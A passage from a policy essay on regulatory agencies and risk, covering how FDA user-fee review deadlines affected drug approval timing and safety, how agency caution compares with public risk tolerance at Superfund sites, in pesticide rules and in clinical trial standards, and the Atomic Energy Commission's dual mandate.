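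An agency fits some of these assumptions, since no statute can list everything the public values and staff time is scarce. But unlike the agent in the model, officials usually care about some of the things their goals omit. FDA reviewers are doctors and scientists, and the statute's safety requirement applies regardless of their timetable. Safety is therefore unlikely to fall to its lowest possible level.

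The agent in the model also never stops improving its score, but many agency goals can be fully met, such as finishing 90% of reviews on time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard an AI system optimizes, to reduce the harm from a badly specified goal. Such a target is a crude version of the same idea for agencies.

Finally, a legislature can change the goal regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes can keep making the principal better off if each new goal covers the features that matter most at the time and the agent does not waste resources. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and must not obstruct changes to the goal. They show that freezing the omitted features at their current levels would work too, but concede that this is hard when those features are numerous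 and unknown.

Congress revises FDA's review goals only every five years, and the harm from a drug may take longer than that to become clear. FDA also negotiates the goals with the drug industry before Congress votes on renewing the program, so the agency has a large say in the goals it is given.

### The user-fee bargain

In the 1970s and 1980s, FDA's critics complained more about slow approvals than about refusals of good drugs. Since 1962 the drug-approval statute had required a decision within 180 days of filing unless the applicant agreed to more time. FDA routinely took much longer, and the average review in 1991 lasted 33 months.

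Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay a fee when they apply for approval and annual fees for drugs already on the market, and FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025.

In return, FDA accepted goals for how quickly it reviews applications. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the early goals. By 1997 FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs are those that offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory alternative. When Congress renewed the program in 1997, the standard goal fell to 10 months, taking full effect by 2002. The staff of FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

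In discussing rulemaking, the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can set either nonbinding time frames or hard deadlines for agencies, and can attach penalties. FDA lists its user-fee goals in a letter of commitments to Congress, and no law requires it to meet them. But its authority to collect the fees expires every five years, and Congress has linked renewal to FDA's performance. By 2008 the fees provided about half of the $680 million that FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News's *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

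Missing a date also hurts FDA's reputation. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has led much of the research on these goals, told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?*, that this is the main harm to the agency from missing any single date, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to criticize it. The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. Goals with no legal force, backed by money and attention, apparently shortened reviews after a statutory deadline had failed to do so for 30 years.

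FDA can meet a goal date by refusing a drug, so reviewers who run out of time don't have to approve it. FDA refused tolebrutinib in the same month as its goal date. Once the date has passed, the drug can no longer help FDA meet its annual target, however quickly reviewers finish, so they have a strong reason to hurry just before the date and much less reason just after it.

### Approvals just before the goal date

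For their 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn collected the approval times of all drugs with new active ingredients from 1950 to 2004. Harvard Magazine reports that between 1993 and 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its goal date as at any other time in its review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months afterward. The researchers found no such cluster of approvals in the decades before the user-fee law.

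*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the data to 1,034 drugs and to 2008. For each month of the review, it estimated the chance that FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month goal for priority drugs, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the goal was 12 months, and in the tenth month after the goal changed to 10. The drop right after the 10-month date was not statistically significant, but it is hard to see what other than the goal could have moved the peak.

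### Were those drugs less safe?

Reviewers might just be leaving their paperwork until the last month, which would harm nobody, so the 2008 study also compared what happened to drugs after approval. It covered 313 drugs that FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved in the last two months before the goal date, 14 (14%) were later taken off the market for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, FDA's strongest label warning, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

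Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For drugs approved just before the goal date, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a black-box warning were 4.4 times as high, and the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet, were 3.3 times as high. The margins of error were wide, and for withdrawals the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from a little above 1 to more than 25.

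The margins of error were wide because so few drugs had serious problems, and for the same reason a few mistakes in the data could matter a lot. If wrong approval dates had caused three of the 14 drugs to be counted in the wrong period, the correct rates would have been about 12% and 5% instead of 14% and 3%.

FDA said its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and its staff sent the journal a detailed letter disputing the results. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, said FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and that the dates were guidelines. According to KFF Health News, another official had told managers earlier that year that they could miss a date if necessary. This fits Woodcock's description, but it also suggests that managers had felt they needed permission.

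A deeper problem with the comparison is that drugs approved at other times include both easy cases that finished early and drugs that FDA first sent back to the company for more work. The drugs sent back may be safer than those approved just before the date because the company had to supply more evidence, even if nobody rushed the latter. The researchers did check for some differences and found, for example, that drugs approved just before the date were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to treat diseases that put many people in the hospital.

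The 2012 paper repeated the safety analysis with 337 drugs, comparing drugs for the same condition and adjusting for priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the disease. The odds ratio was 6.9 for safety withdrawals (plausible range roughly 1.5 to 32, judging by the standard errors) and 3.3 for black-box warnings (roughly 1.2 to 8.7). FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts for the drugs approved close to the date. The result for dosage forms shrank to 1.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The drugs approved just before the date did not do significantly better than the others in any of the checks that Carpenter and colleagues ran on these results.

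They suspect that the harm comes from the last weeks of a review, when FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the goals were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. If the problem is mainly in the labels, a hurried review may lead doctors to misuse a drug that deserved approval, rather than let an unsafe drug onto the market.

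FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this paper too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that it contains clear data errors and omits obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. After cleaning the data and accounting for more of these differences, they find no robust or statistically significant link between review deadlines and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed FDA's letter about the 2008 study, so they were defending their agency's position, just as Carpenter was defending his own earlier findings.

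There is strong evidence that the goals changed the timing of FDA drug approvals, but much weaker evidence that this made the drugs less safe. The safety evidence depends on a few dozen cases at most and on disputed choices about which drugs to compare. With so few cases, a statistically insignificant result does not show that the effect is zero. A moderate increase in risk seems plausible, but the figure of 5.5 is too uncertain to rely on.

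### Deadlines that no legislature set

A more recent paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), examines a different kind of deadline, using drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. About 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major national holidays.

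The official targets in these places differ in length and start when a company applies, so they would not produce a worldwide surge in December. Cohen and colleagues think the surge happens because officials want to finish pending work before a new period begins. In years when an agency had approved few drugs by the end of November, it approved especially many in December.

Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more reports of hospitalization, life-threatening reactions and death, even compared with drugs approved in the same year for the same type of disease. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for market size and priority status. Drugs approved in December did not seem harder to review, judging by how new their chemistry and mechanism of action were. Among a subset of US drugs with known application dates, the researchers found no sign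 that companies had timed their applications to get a December review.

This pattern supports Carpenter's suspicion that hurry makes approvals less safe, and the user-fee goals can't explain it. It also weakens the case for blaming Congress, since officials in five drug systems seem to rush even when no legislature tells them to. Removing the statutory pressure would probably leave some of the problem.

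Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried officials lean toward approving drugs rather than rejecting them because outsiders judge agencies by the number of drugs they approve, while side effects take years to appear. This is the multitask problem again, but without a formal reward. They propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods another review before final approval.

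In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not observe how much patients gained from the same drugs. If agencies are generally too cautious, hasty approvals might even do more good than harm, but that would hardly justify lower standards only for drugs that happen to come up for approval in December.

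### Was the speed worth it?

A deadline can cause some deaths and still do more good than harm, because patients also die waiting for drugs. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) tried to compare the two effects for the user-fee program. It used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster access was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers and another $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies. It estimated that the total gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

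They estimated that the program had also led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They assumed that the program had caused every safety withdrawal since it began, and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even on these harsh assumptions, the gains were at least 2.5 times as large as the losses.

The limit of 56,000 is less extreme than it looks, because it covers only drugs that left the market. A rushed review can also hurt people through a drug that stays on sale with a poor label, and the 2012 paper found more black-box warnings as well as more withdrawals. The gains are sums of money converted into years of life, not a count of patients who lived longer, and they include company profits. They also depend on what people paid for drugs, sometimes before anyone knew how dangerous those drugs were.

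The strength of the case for the program depends heavily on whose gains are counted. In related work, Philipson and Sun put the total gain from faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the total gain exceeds the highest estimate of the safety cost. But patients bear nearly all of that cost, and the lowest estimate of the gain to consumers alone, $7 billion, is well below the highest estimate of the cost. On mid-range estimates, patients still gain more than they lose, so the program was probably good for them overall, though less clearly than the totals suggest.

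These estimates are compatible with Carpenter's findings because the comparisons differ. Philipson and his co-authors compare the whole program, including the extra reviewers, with the slower system before it. Carpenter compares drugs approved near the goal date with other drugs in the same program. In the review team example, the extra hours could make the public better off even while the reward for speed took time away from safety. Carpenter and his colleagues say the deadlines may have had a positive net benefit.

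If both are right, Congress might keep most of the speed and avoid some of the harm by changing the form of the goal. Carpenter would rely less on deadlines and more on hiring. In a model he built with a colleague, doubling the penalty for a missed deadline can make errors four times as large, or more, so a milder penalty could make them much smaller. A goal for average review time would also remove the sudden loss of credit after a fixed date. FDA could then review easy drugs faster and spend longer on difficult ones, although it might leave a few of those waiting for years.

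FDA's goals have changed somewhat since these studies. In 2012 FDA and the industry agreed to start the clock for drugs with new active ingredients 60 days after submission, effectively giving reviewers two more months. Missed dates became more common around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, after more than a decade in which FDA almost always acted on time, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*. FDA has less reason to rush if it can miss a date without losing its funding.

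In June 2025, though, FDA announced vouchers that promise selected drugs a decision within one to two months of the final submission. Serious warnings often come years after approval, so it will take time to measure how these reviews affect safety. The current user-fee program expires in September 2027, and Congress will probably have to renew it before that effect is known.

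## Do agencies accept more or less risk than the public would?

Anyone who calls an agency too cautious or too lax needs to know how much risk the public would accept. Researchers estimate this from surveys, from the choices people make when their own money or safety is at stake, and from the conclusions small groups of citizens reach after studying an issue. These methods can produce very different estimates for the same danger.

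### Measuring what the public would accept

Economists mostly study people's choices, especially their choices of job. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for work that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual chance of dying. Each year, they receive an extra $10 million in total, and on average one more of them dies. Economists say these workers value a statistical life at $10 million. Viscusi (2006), an economist who has produced many such estimates, explains in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that a well-informed person would trade money against risk at the same rate when choosing a job, product or neighborhood. An agency that spends at a very different rate is probably accepting more or less risk than people choose for themselves.

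Wages for dangerous jobs are an imperfect guide to how much risk the public would accept. People who take these jobs may mind danger less than most, or may not know how dangerous the work is. Wages also reflect what people want in return for accepting a risk, whereas under regulation they usually pay to remove one. In theory the two amounts should be nearly equal for small risks, but Viscusi notes that in experiments people may demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. Whether an agency looks too cautious or too lax could therefore depend on which amount is used.

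Researchers can also observe people's choices in house prices. In *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk*, Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi (2002) studied homes near seven Superfund sites around Grand Rapids, Michigan. Superfund is the federal program for cleaning up the most dangerous toxic waste. Between 1990 and 1992, EPA published a risk assessment for each site, and on average the sites turned out to be less dangerous than Superfund sites elsewhere. Using houses that sold more than once, the researchers estimated that this news raised prices by an average of $56 to $87. This implies that buyers valued avoiding one case of cancer at $4.3 million to $8.3 million, close to the value of a life estimated in wage studies.

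An earlier study by the same researchers had put the figure at $51 million before EPA's reports and $4 million afterward. The $51 million estimate assumed that residents already knew the true risk. If they actually believed it was ten times as high, the same house prices would imply only about $5 million. Much of what looked like an extreme dislike of cancer may have come from overestimating its likelihood. The figures from after the reports are therefore a better guide to what an informed public would accept.

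Surveys can cover dangers that have no market price, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Reason's *Fear Factor* describes an experiment by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students said they would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional account of cancer. The account did not make cancer any more likely, but some students may have learned from it what the disease is like, so the higher figure is not necessarily wrong.

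Groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss it come closest to an informed public. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, set up such a group, called the Citizens Council. One of the council's reports, in 2008, was on how much the severity of an illness should matter. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) reports that FDA's public meetings with patients revealed a gap between the patients' view of risks and benefits and the agency's. But such groups are small and may not be typical, and citizens who have studied a question for days may no longer think like the people they represent.

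Superfund shows how much the methods' results can differ. Communities often lobby for expensive cleanups, while house prices suggest that residents would pay only modest sums themselves. A book review from the Independent Institute, a free-market research group, concludes that people would spend less of their own money on a cleanup than they demand from the federal government, because other taxpayers share the bill. That is probably part of the explanation, but residents may also believe that whoever polluted the site should clean it up whatever the cost, and house prices don't measure that belief.

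### Should agencies follow public fears or correct them?

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks agencies should take ordinary people's judgments of risk seriously. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described studies in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of annual deaths.

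The students and League members thought nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, so they had not simply overestimated those deaths. They also cared about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, whether the people exposed to it had a choice, and how well scientists understood it. Slovic concluded that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that each side has something to learn from the other.

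Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, took nearly the opposite view in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). As an appeals judge, he had heard a case about a waste site in New Hampshire that was mostly cleaned up. The remaining work would cost about $9.3 million and raise the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245. As Viscusi and Gayer recount in *Behavioral Public Choice*, Breyer pointed out that the site was an unoccupied swamp, so no children were there to eat the soil. He blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write strict statutes and agencies to make cautious assumptions, which then alarm the public further. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to direct money toward larger risks.

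In *Availability Cascades* (1999), Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that such alarm spreads because people judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. Each person who expresses fear makes the danger easier for others to think of, and those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Demand for regulation can then grow without any new evidence.

Slovic's critics can point out that some public fears rest on factual errors. Viscusi reports that people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. In surveys between 1985 and 1998, Americans put a smoker's lifetime chance of lung cancer at 43% to 48%, while government estimates ranged from 6% to 13%. Fears can also persist after their cause is gone. Perrier never regained its earlier share of the bottled water market after a scare over traces of benzene, even though the company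 had removed the benzene. An agency can't spend the same money on both a tiny risk and a bigger one, so following the public's fears can lead to more deaths. People who understood this might not want their agency to act on their first reaction.

But even a count of deaths depends on value judgments. Someone has to decide whether to count lives or years of life, and whether a danger that a factory imposes on its neighbors is worse than an equal danger that climbers choose. Experts have no special authority on such questions, a point Aranson and colleagues made about delegation in general. Officials may also share the public's biases. Viscusi and Gayer describe research in which judges estimated the frequency of various causes of death more accurately than the public did. But in another study, most judges recommended marketing a drug with a known risk over a new drug whose risk was uncertain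 but lower.

The definition of divergence settles part of this dispute. Agencies should correct the public's factual mistakes and respect its values. But it is sometimes unclear whether a fear reflects a mistake or a value. Suppose one car has a 2 in 1,000 chance of a defect, and another is equally likely to be a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance or one with a 3 in 1,000 chance. The overall risk is the same, but many people would prefer the first car. Viscusi and Gayer call this irrational. But when Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against similar choices in 1974, most still avoided the unknown odds. If people keep a preference after hearing a fair explanation, it is hard for an agency to dismiss it as a mistake.

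### Hazardous waste cleanups

Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is "clean"?*, estimated what cleanups at 150 Superfund sites would achieve. At half of these sites, the danger amounted to less than a tenth of one cancer case, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*. Cleanup would prevent some cancer at 145 sites, but at 101 of these it would cost more than $100 million per case prevented. That is at least 12 times the highest value that Grand Rapids home buyers seemed to put on avoiding a case.

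The costs were high partly because EPA considered the risk to a person who might live on a site, although only 14 of the 150 sites had residents. Suppose pollution at an empty site would give one future resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, while pollution at a second site gives each of 10,000 current neighbors a 1 in 100,000 chance. On average, the second site causes 100 times as many cases. But if EPA looks only at the risk to the most exposed person, the empty site seems more urgent.

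EPA also made cautious assumptions at several steps of its calculations. It multiplied figures for how much of a chemical was present, how often people would touch or swallow it, how much they would take in, and how strongly it causes cancer. If each of these four figures has only a 5% chance of being too low, Viscusi and Gayer multiply those chances and conclude that the true risk has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being as high as the estimate.

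Their figure is too small, because the true risk could also be that high if one factor were extreme and the others only fairly high. If the four factors are independent and vary equally, with their logarithms following a bell curve, the chance of a true risk that high is about 1 in 2,000, so the estimate is still very cautious. In a check of actual assessments, more than two-thirds of EPA's estimates for soil and groundwater were above the 99th percentile of the range of likely risks.

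EPA was stricter at some sites than at others, which a general preference for safety would not explain. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, examined decisions at 130 sites and found that the target level of risk depended largely on political factors and on biases in judging risk. Officials seemed to stay too close to an initial figure and to give too much weight to dangers that came easily to mind. They did not distinguish between current residents and people who might move in later. Politics influenced cost per case most at the least efficient cleanups.

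EPA did consider cost, however. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) analyzed its choices at more than 100 sites and found that it preferred burning contaminated soil to containing it in place, but not at any price. At larger sites it seemed willing to spend up to $40 million more to burn the soil. They found little evidence that this trade-off depended on the social and economic makeup of the surrounding community.

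Congress is also partly to blame for expensive cleanups. It suspected the Reagan administration of going easy on polluters, so in 1986 it directed EPA to favor permanent remedies and meet strict standards. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Hamilton and Viscusi 1997) attributes the program's problems partly to the statute and partly to how EPA carried it out.

The main objection to this research is that it counts only cancer. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that at mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, the main danger is often nervous system damage from lead. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) found that living close to a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Where cleanups prevent such harm, judging them by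 their cost per case of cancer understates their benefits.

House prices suggest that local residents gain little from Superfund cleanups. Economists compared areas around the first 400 sites that EPA chose for cleanup with areas around 290 sites that narrowly missed qualifying. They found no clear difference in how property values changed, although the average cleanup cost $43 million. But buyers may not know about every danger, so house prices may understate what residents gain.

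Most of these studies measure how far EPA was from a cost-benefit standard. House prices reflect what the neighbors would accept, but not what they or anyone else would think after hearing all the evidence. At sites with a very small danger and nobody living nearby, the cost per case is so high that EPA was probably more cautious than an informed public would be. The evidence is much weaker for sites with lead or other hazards.

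### Pesticides

Unlike the Superfund law, the pesticide statute requires EPA to weigh risks against benefits. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper et al., 1992) examines EPA's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban particular uses of pesticides that might cause cancer. EPA was more likely to ban a use if it posed a greater risk to people or wildlife, and less likely if it was more valuable to farmers.

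These two effects imply a value that EPA put on preventing a case of cancer. If one more expected case raises the chance of a ban as much as $35 million in benefits to farmers lowers it, EPA is acting as though it would give up $35 million to prevent the case. Cropper and colleagues found this figure for cancer among workers who apply pesticides. It is several times the value people seem to put on such risks in their own choices, so by that standard EPA was too cautious.

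The study measures how far the agency's decisions were from a cost-benefit standard, not from what the public would accept, since nobody asked the workers or anyone else. It does show that an agency can balance risks and benefits in a fairly orderly way when Congress tells it to. Organized groups also influenced the decisions, with comments from growers making a ban less likely and comments from environmental groups making one more likely. Each group may have supplied useful facts, but the agency may also have been responding to pressure.

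### The cost of saving a year of life

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures, including vaccines, seat belts and pollution controls, and converted each to the cost of saving one year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

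They also sorted government regulations by the agency responsible. The median cost per year of life saved was $23,000 for the Federal Aviation Administration, $88,000 for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and $7.6 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). At these medians, the money spent to save one year of life through an EPA regulation could have saved about 330 years through aviation safety, if enough aviation measures were available at the same cost.

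The public may want to pay more to prevent some deaths than others, perhaps because it fears cancer more than a crash or objects more to dangers that people did not choose. But even if everyone valued avoiding cancer four times as much, as the students did after the emotional account, that would explain only a small part of a gap of more than 300 to one.

Tengs and colleagues included measures that nobody had put into practice, so the gap does not show how differently the agencies behaved. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has pointed out that most of the environmental measures in a later analysis of the same data had not been put into practice. When EPA rejects a rule that would cost many millions of dollars per year of life saved, the high figure is evidence of restraint. The estimates also count only deaths, so a rule that protects children's brains or a river can look very wasteful.

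This study compares protective measures with one another, not with what the public wants, so it is best read as evidence of inconsistency. If society pays for expensive measures while some cheap ones go unused, it could save more lives for the same money. That does not mean it should spend less overall, since an informed public might choose to bring the neglected areas up to a higher standard.

### Clinical trials and the severity of disease

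Statisticians conventionally allow a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. In a clinical trial, this covers both apparent benefit and apparent harm, so an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of looking useful by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate how much this limit should vary with the severity of the disease.

They compare the harm from each kind of error on a scale where 1 is death. They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, based on US data about the side effects of medical treatment. For the harm of rejecting an effective drug, they use the severity of the disease, calculated from the deaths and disability it causes. They assume that half of the drugs entering a trial work, then find the trial size and standard of proof that minimize the total harm, including harm to patients who receive an ineffective drug during the trial and to those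 who wait for an effective one.

The approval threshold from the discussion of agencies' motives, B/(B + H), illustrates the result. For pancreatic cancer, which has a severity of 0.71, the threshold is 0.71/0.78, or 91%, so patients gain on average from approval unless the drug is more than 91% likely to be ineffective. For prostate cancer, which has a severity of only 0.05 because most patients live with it for a long time, the threshold is 42%.

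| Disease | Severity | Best limit on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five. The final version of the paper, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

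These figures depend heavily on what share of drugs work. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 10% worked and the trial stayed the same size, the paper's formula would give a limit of about 9%. That is still looser than the usual standard, so the finding that the limit for pancreatic cancer should be looser is more reliable than the estimate of how much looser.

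It is also unclear how well 2.5% describes what FDA does. FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and an ineffective drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. But it has also approved drugs with mixed results, such as eteplirsen for a fatal muscle disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's in 2021. Isakov and colleagues therefore measured the difference between a statistical convention and a standard based on the burden of disease. They did not ask patients or the public how to weigh the two errors.

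Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) came closer to doing so in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. They then worked out the best standard for a device that would give patients an extra year of life with marked physical limits, but would raise the chance of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the chance of complications by 10 points.

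The patients' answers implied that approving an ineffective device would be about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. In a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit on false positives was 3.2%, slightly looser than 2.5%. For the more risk-tolerant patients, many of whom already had a heart device, the best limit was 9.4%. The more cautious patients would not have wanted this device even if it worked. An agency that matched the average would still be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

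Of these studies of regulatory standards, this one comes closest to measuring how far a standard is from what people themselves prefer, though it covers only patients' preferences, as stated in a survey. Device makers and FDA funded the study, and employees of both helped write it. The result also depends on the device. For one that raised the chance of complications by 12.5 percentage points rather than 10, the best limit would be 1.3%, so the usual standard would be too lax.

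In January 2026, FDA took a step toward allowing other approaches when it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the draft's first design method still controls the usual false positive rate. The guidance was still a draft in March, when another post on the blog, *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), praised FDA for treating earlier evidence as information rather than as subjective belief.

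### Officials and voters

*Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* tests whether cautious people choose to work for the government, which might make agencies cautious. Its experiments measured how much managers in government and business changed their choices when the same options were described differently, and how strongly they favored existing arrangements. The public managers were no more risk averse or attached to the status quo than the private ones, and under some conditions they may have been less so. Those who were more motivated to serve the public were not more cautious either.

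Managers in an experiment do not face a hearing in Congress if a patient dies, so real agencies could still be very cautious despite these results. But the results suggest that such caution is more likely to come from the job than from the sort of person who takes it. If so, Congress could reduce it more by changing what officials get blamed for than by changing whom agencies hire.

Agencies may accept more risk than the public would in some cases. Eckerd (2014) suggests in *Risk Management and Risk Avoidance in Agency Decision Making* that public managers tend to see risk as something to manage, while citizens tend to think it is best avoided. For example, an official might approve a waste facility because monitoring could catch a leak early, while the neighbors ask why they should have the facility at all.

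Eckerd offers this as one reason why public comments so often fail to change decisions. If the two sides are answering different questions, more hearings may not help much. Some of the difference might disappear if citizens knew as much as the managers, but citizens may also trust the monitoring less or object to bearing a risk for other people's benefit. More information about the facility would not necessarily change their minds.

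An online experiment in Britain in 2021 compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for voters. The 1,059 participants played in groups of one voter and two politicians, an incumbent and a challenger. Each politician divided ten points between a safe option and a gamble that paid about 17% more on average but could lose everything staked on it. The voter then chose between the politicians, who earned money for winning.

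Voters wanted politicians who shared their own attitude to risk. They re-elected 85% of incumbents whose choice was closer than the challenger's to what they wanted, but only 24% of those whose choice was further away. Politicians staked an average of 4.55 points out of ten when playing for themselves and 4.31 when playing for the voter. They were slightly too cautious for the voter, by about a quarter of a point, because they wrongly thought voters would want less risk than they had taken for themselves.

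The experiment also tested whether voters blame politicians for bad luck. Voters were less willing to re-elect the incumbent after a loss that had been the less likely outcome, but a loss that had been likely did not significantly hurt the incumbent's chances. An official who allows a sensible risk may therefore have most to fear from rare disasters, even if everyone knew the odds beforehand. But agency officials do not run for election, and few public dangers have odds as clear as those of a lottery.

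### Direction of the errors

The clearest evidence that agencies are too cautious comes from EPA's handling of small cancer risks from pollution. EPA often spent, or made others spend, far more than people seem to pay to avoid such risks themselves, and the gap is too large for most measurement errors to explain. The trial standard for drugs against the deadliest diseases also looks too strict, but it is less certain by how much, and nobody has checked the criterion used to judge it against the public's views.

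FDA's treatment of chemicals in food is harder to classify. Viscusi compared 267 synthetic chemicals with 98 natural ones. About half of each group caused cancer in tests, and the synthetic chemicals were generally less potent. Yet FDA regulated 47% of the synthetic chemicals and only 34% of the natural ones. Viscusi attributes this to a fear of unfamiliar risks. The law may also contribute, since Congress wrote stricter rules for substances that companies add to food than for those that occur in it naturally. Either way, the treatment is inconsistent, but FDA could be too strict with synthetic chemicals, too lax with natural ones, or both.

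Researchers have found less evidence of agencies accepting too much risk, partly because it is easier to calculate the cost of a rule that an agency issued than to notice one that it never considered. Asbestos regulation, for example, was lax for years, according to Viscusi, even though the danger was substantial and firms could have reduced it at modest cost. After a wave of lawsuits, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued strict standards, which Breyer thought went too far. Someone who studied only those standards would have concluded that regulators were too cautious, and would have overlooked the workers who breathed the dust before the standards existed.

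## What happens when one agency must promote an activity and also guard against its dangers?

Some statutes give an agency competing mandates to promote an activity and to protect the public from it. This can distort decisions more than a deadline does, because FDA can meet a review date by refusing a drug, but an agency can't make an industry grow by refusing approvals. Congress can see growth every year, while a serious accident may never happen during an official's career, so the multitask problem implies that officials will put effort into promotion at the expense of protection.

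Congress has still had reasons to make one agency responsible for both promotion and safety. The two jobs need many of the same experts, and an agency responsible only for safety has little reason to consider the benefits of what it blocks. In the approval model, the public's threshold, B/(B + H), depends on benefit as well as harm, so an agency with both jobs might set that threshold correctly where a pure safety agency would be too strict. US nuclear power is a useful case because Congress has tried both combining the jobs and separating them.

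### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to both encourage and regulate the new industry. The AEC developed reactor designs, helped utilities pay for early plants, and then decided whether those plants were safe enough to license.

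The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the backup water mostly failed to reach the core. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling standards, and some said the agency had discouraged them from saying so. The AEC tightened the standards at the end of 1973, which showed that it could correct itself, but by then many in Congress no longer trusted it.

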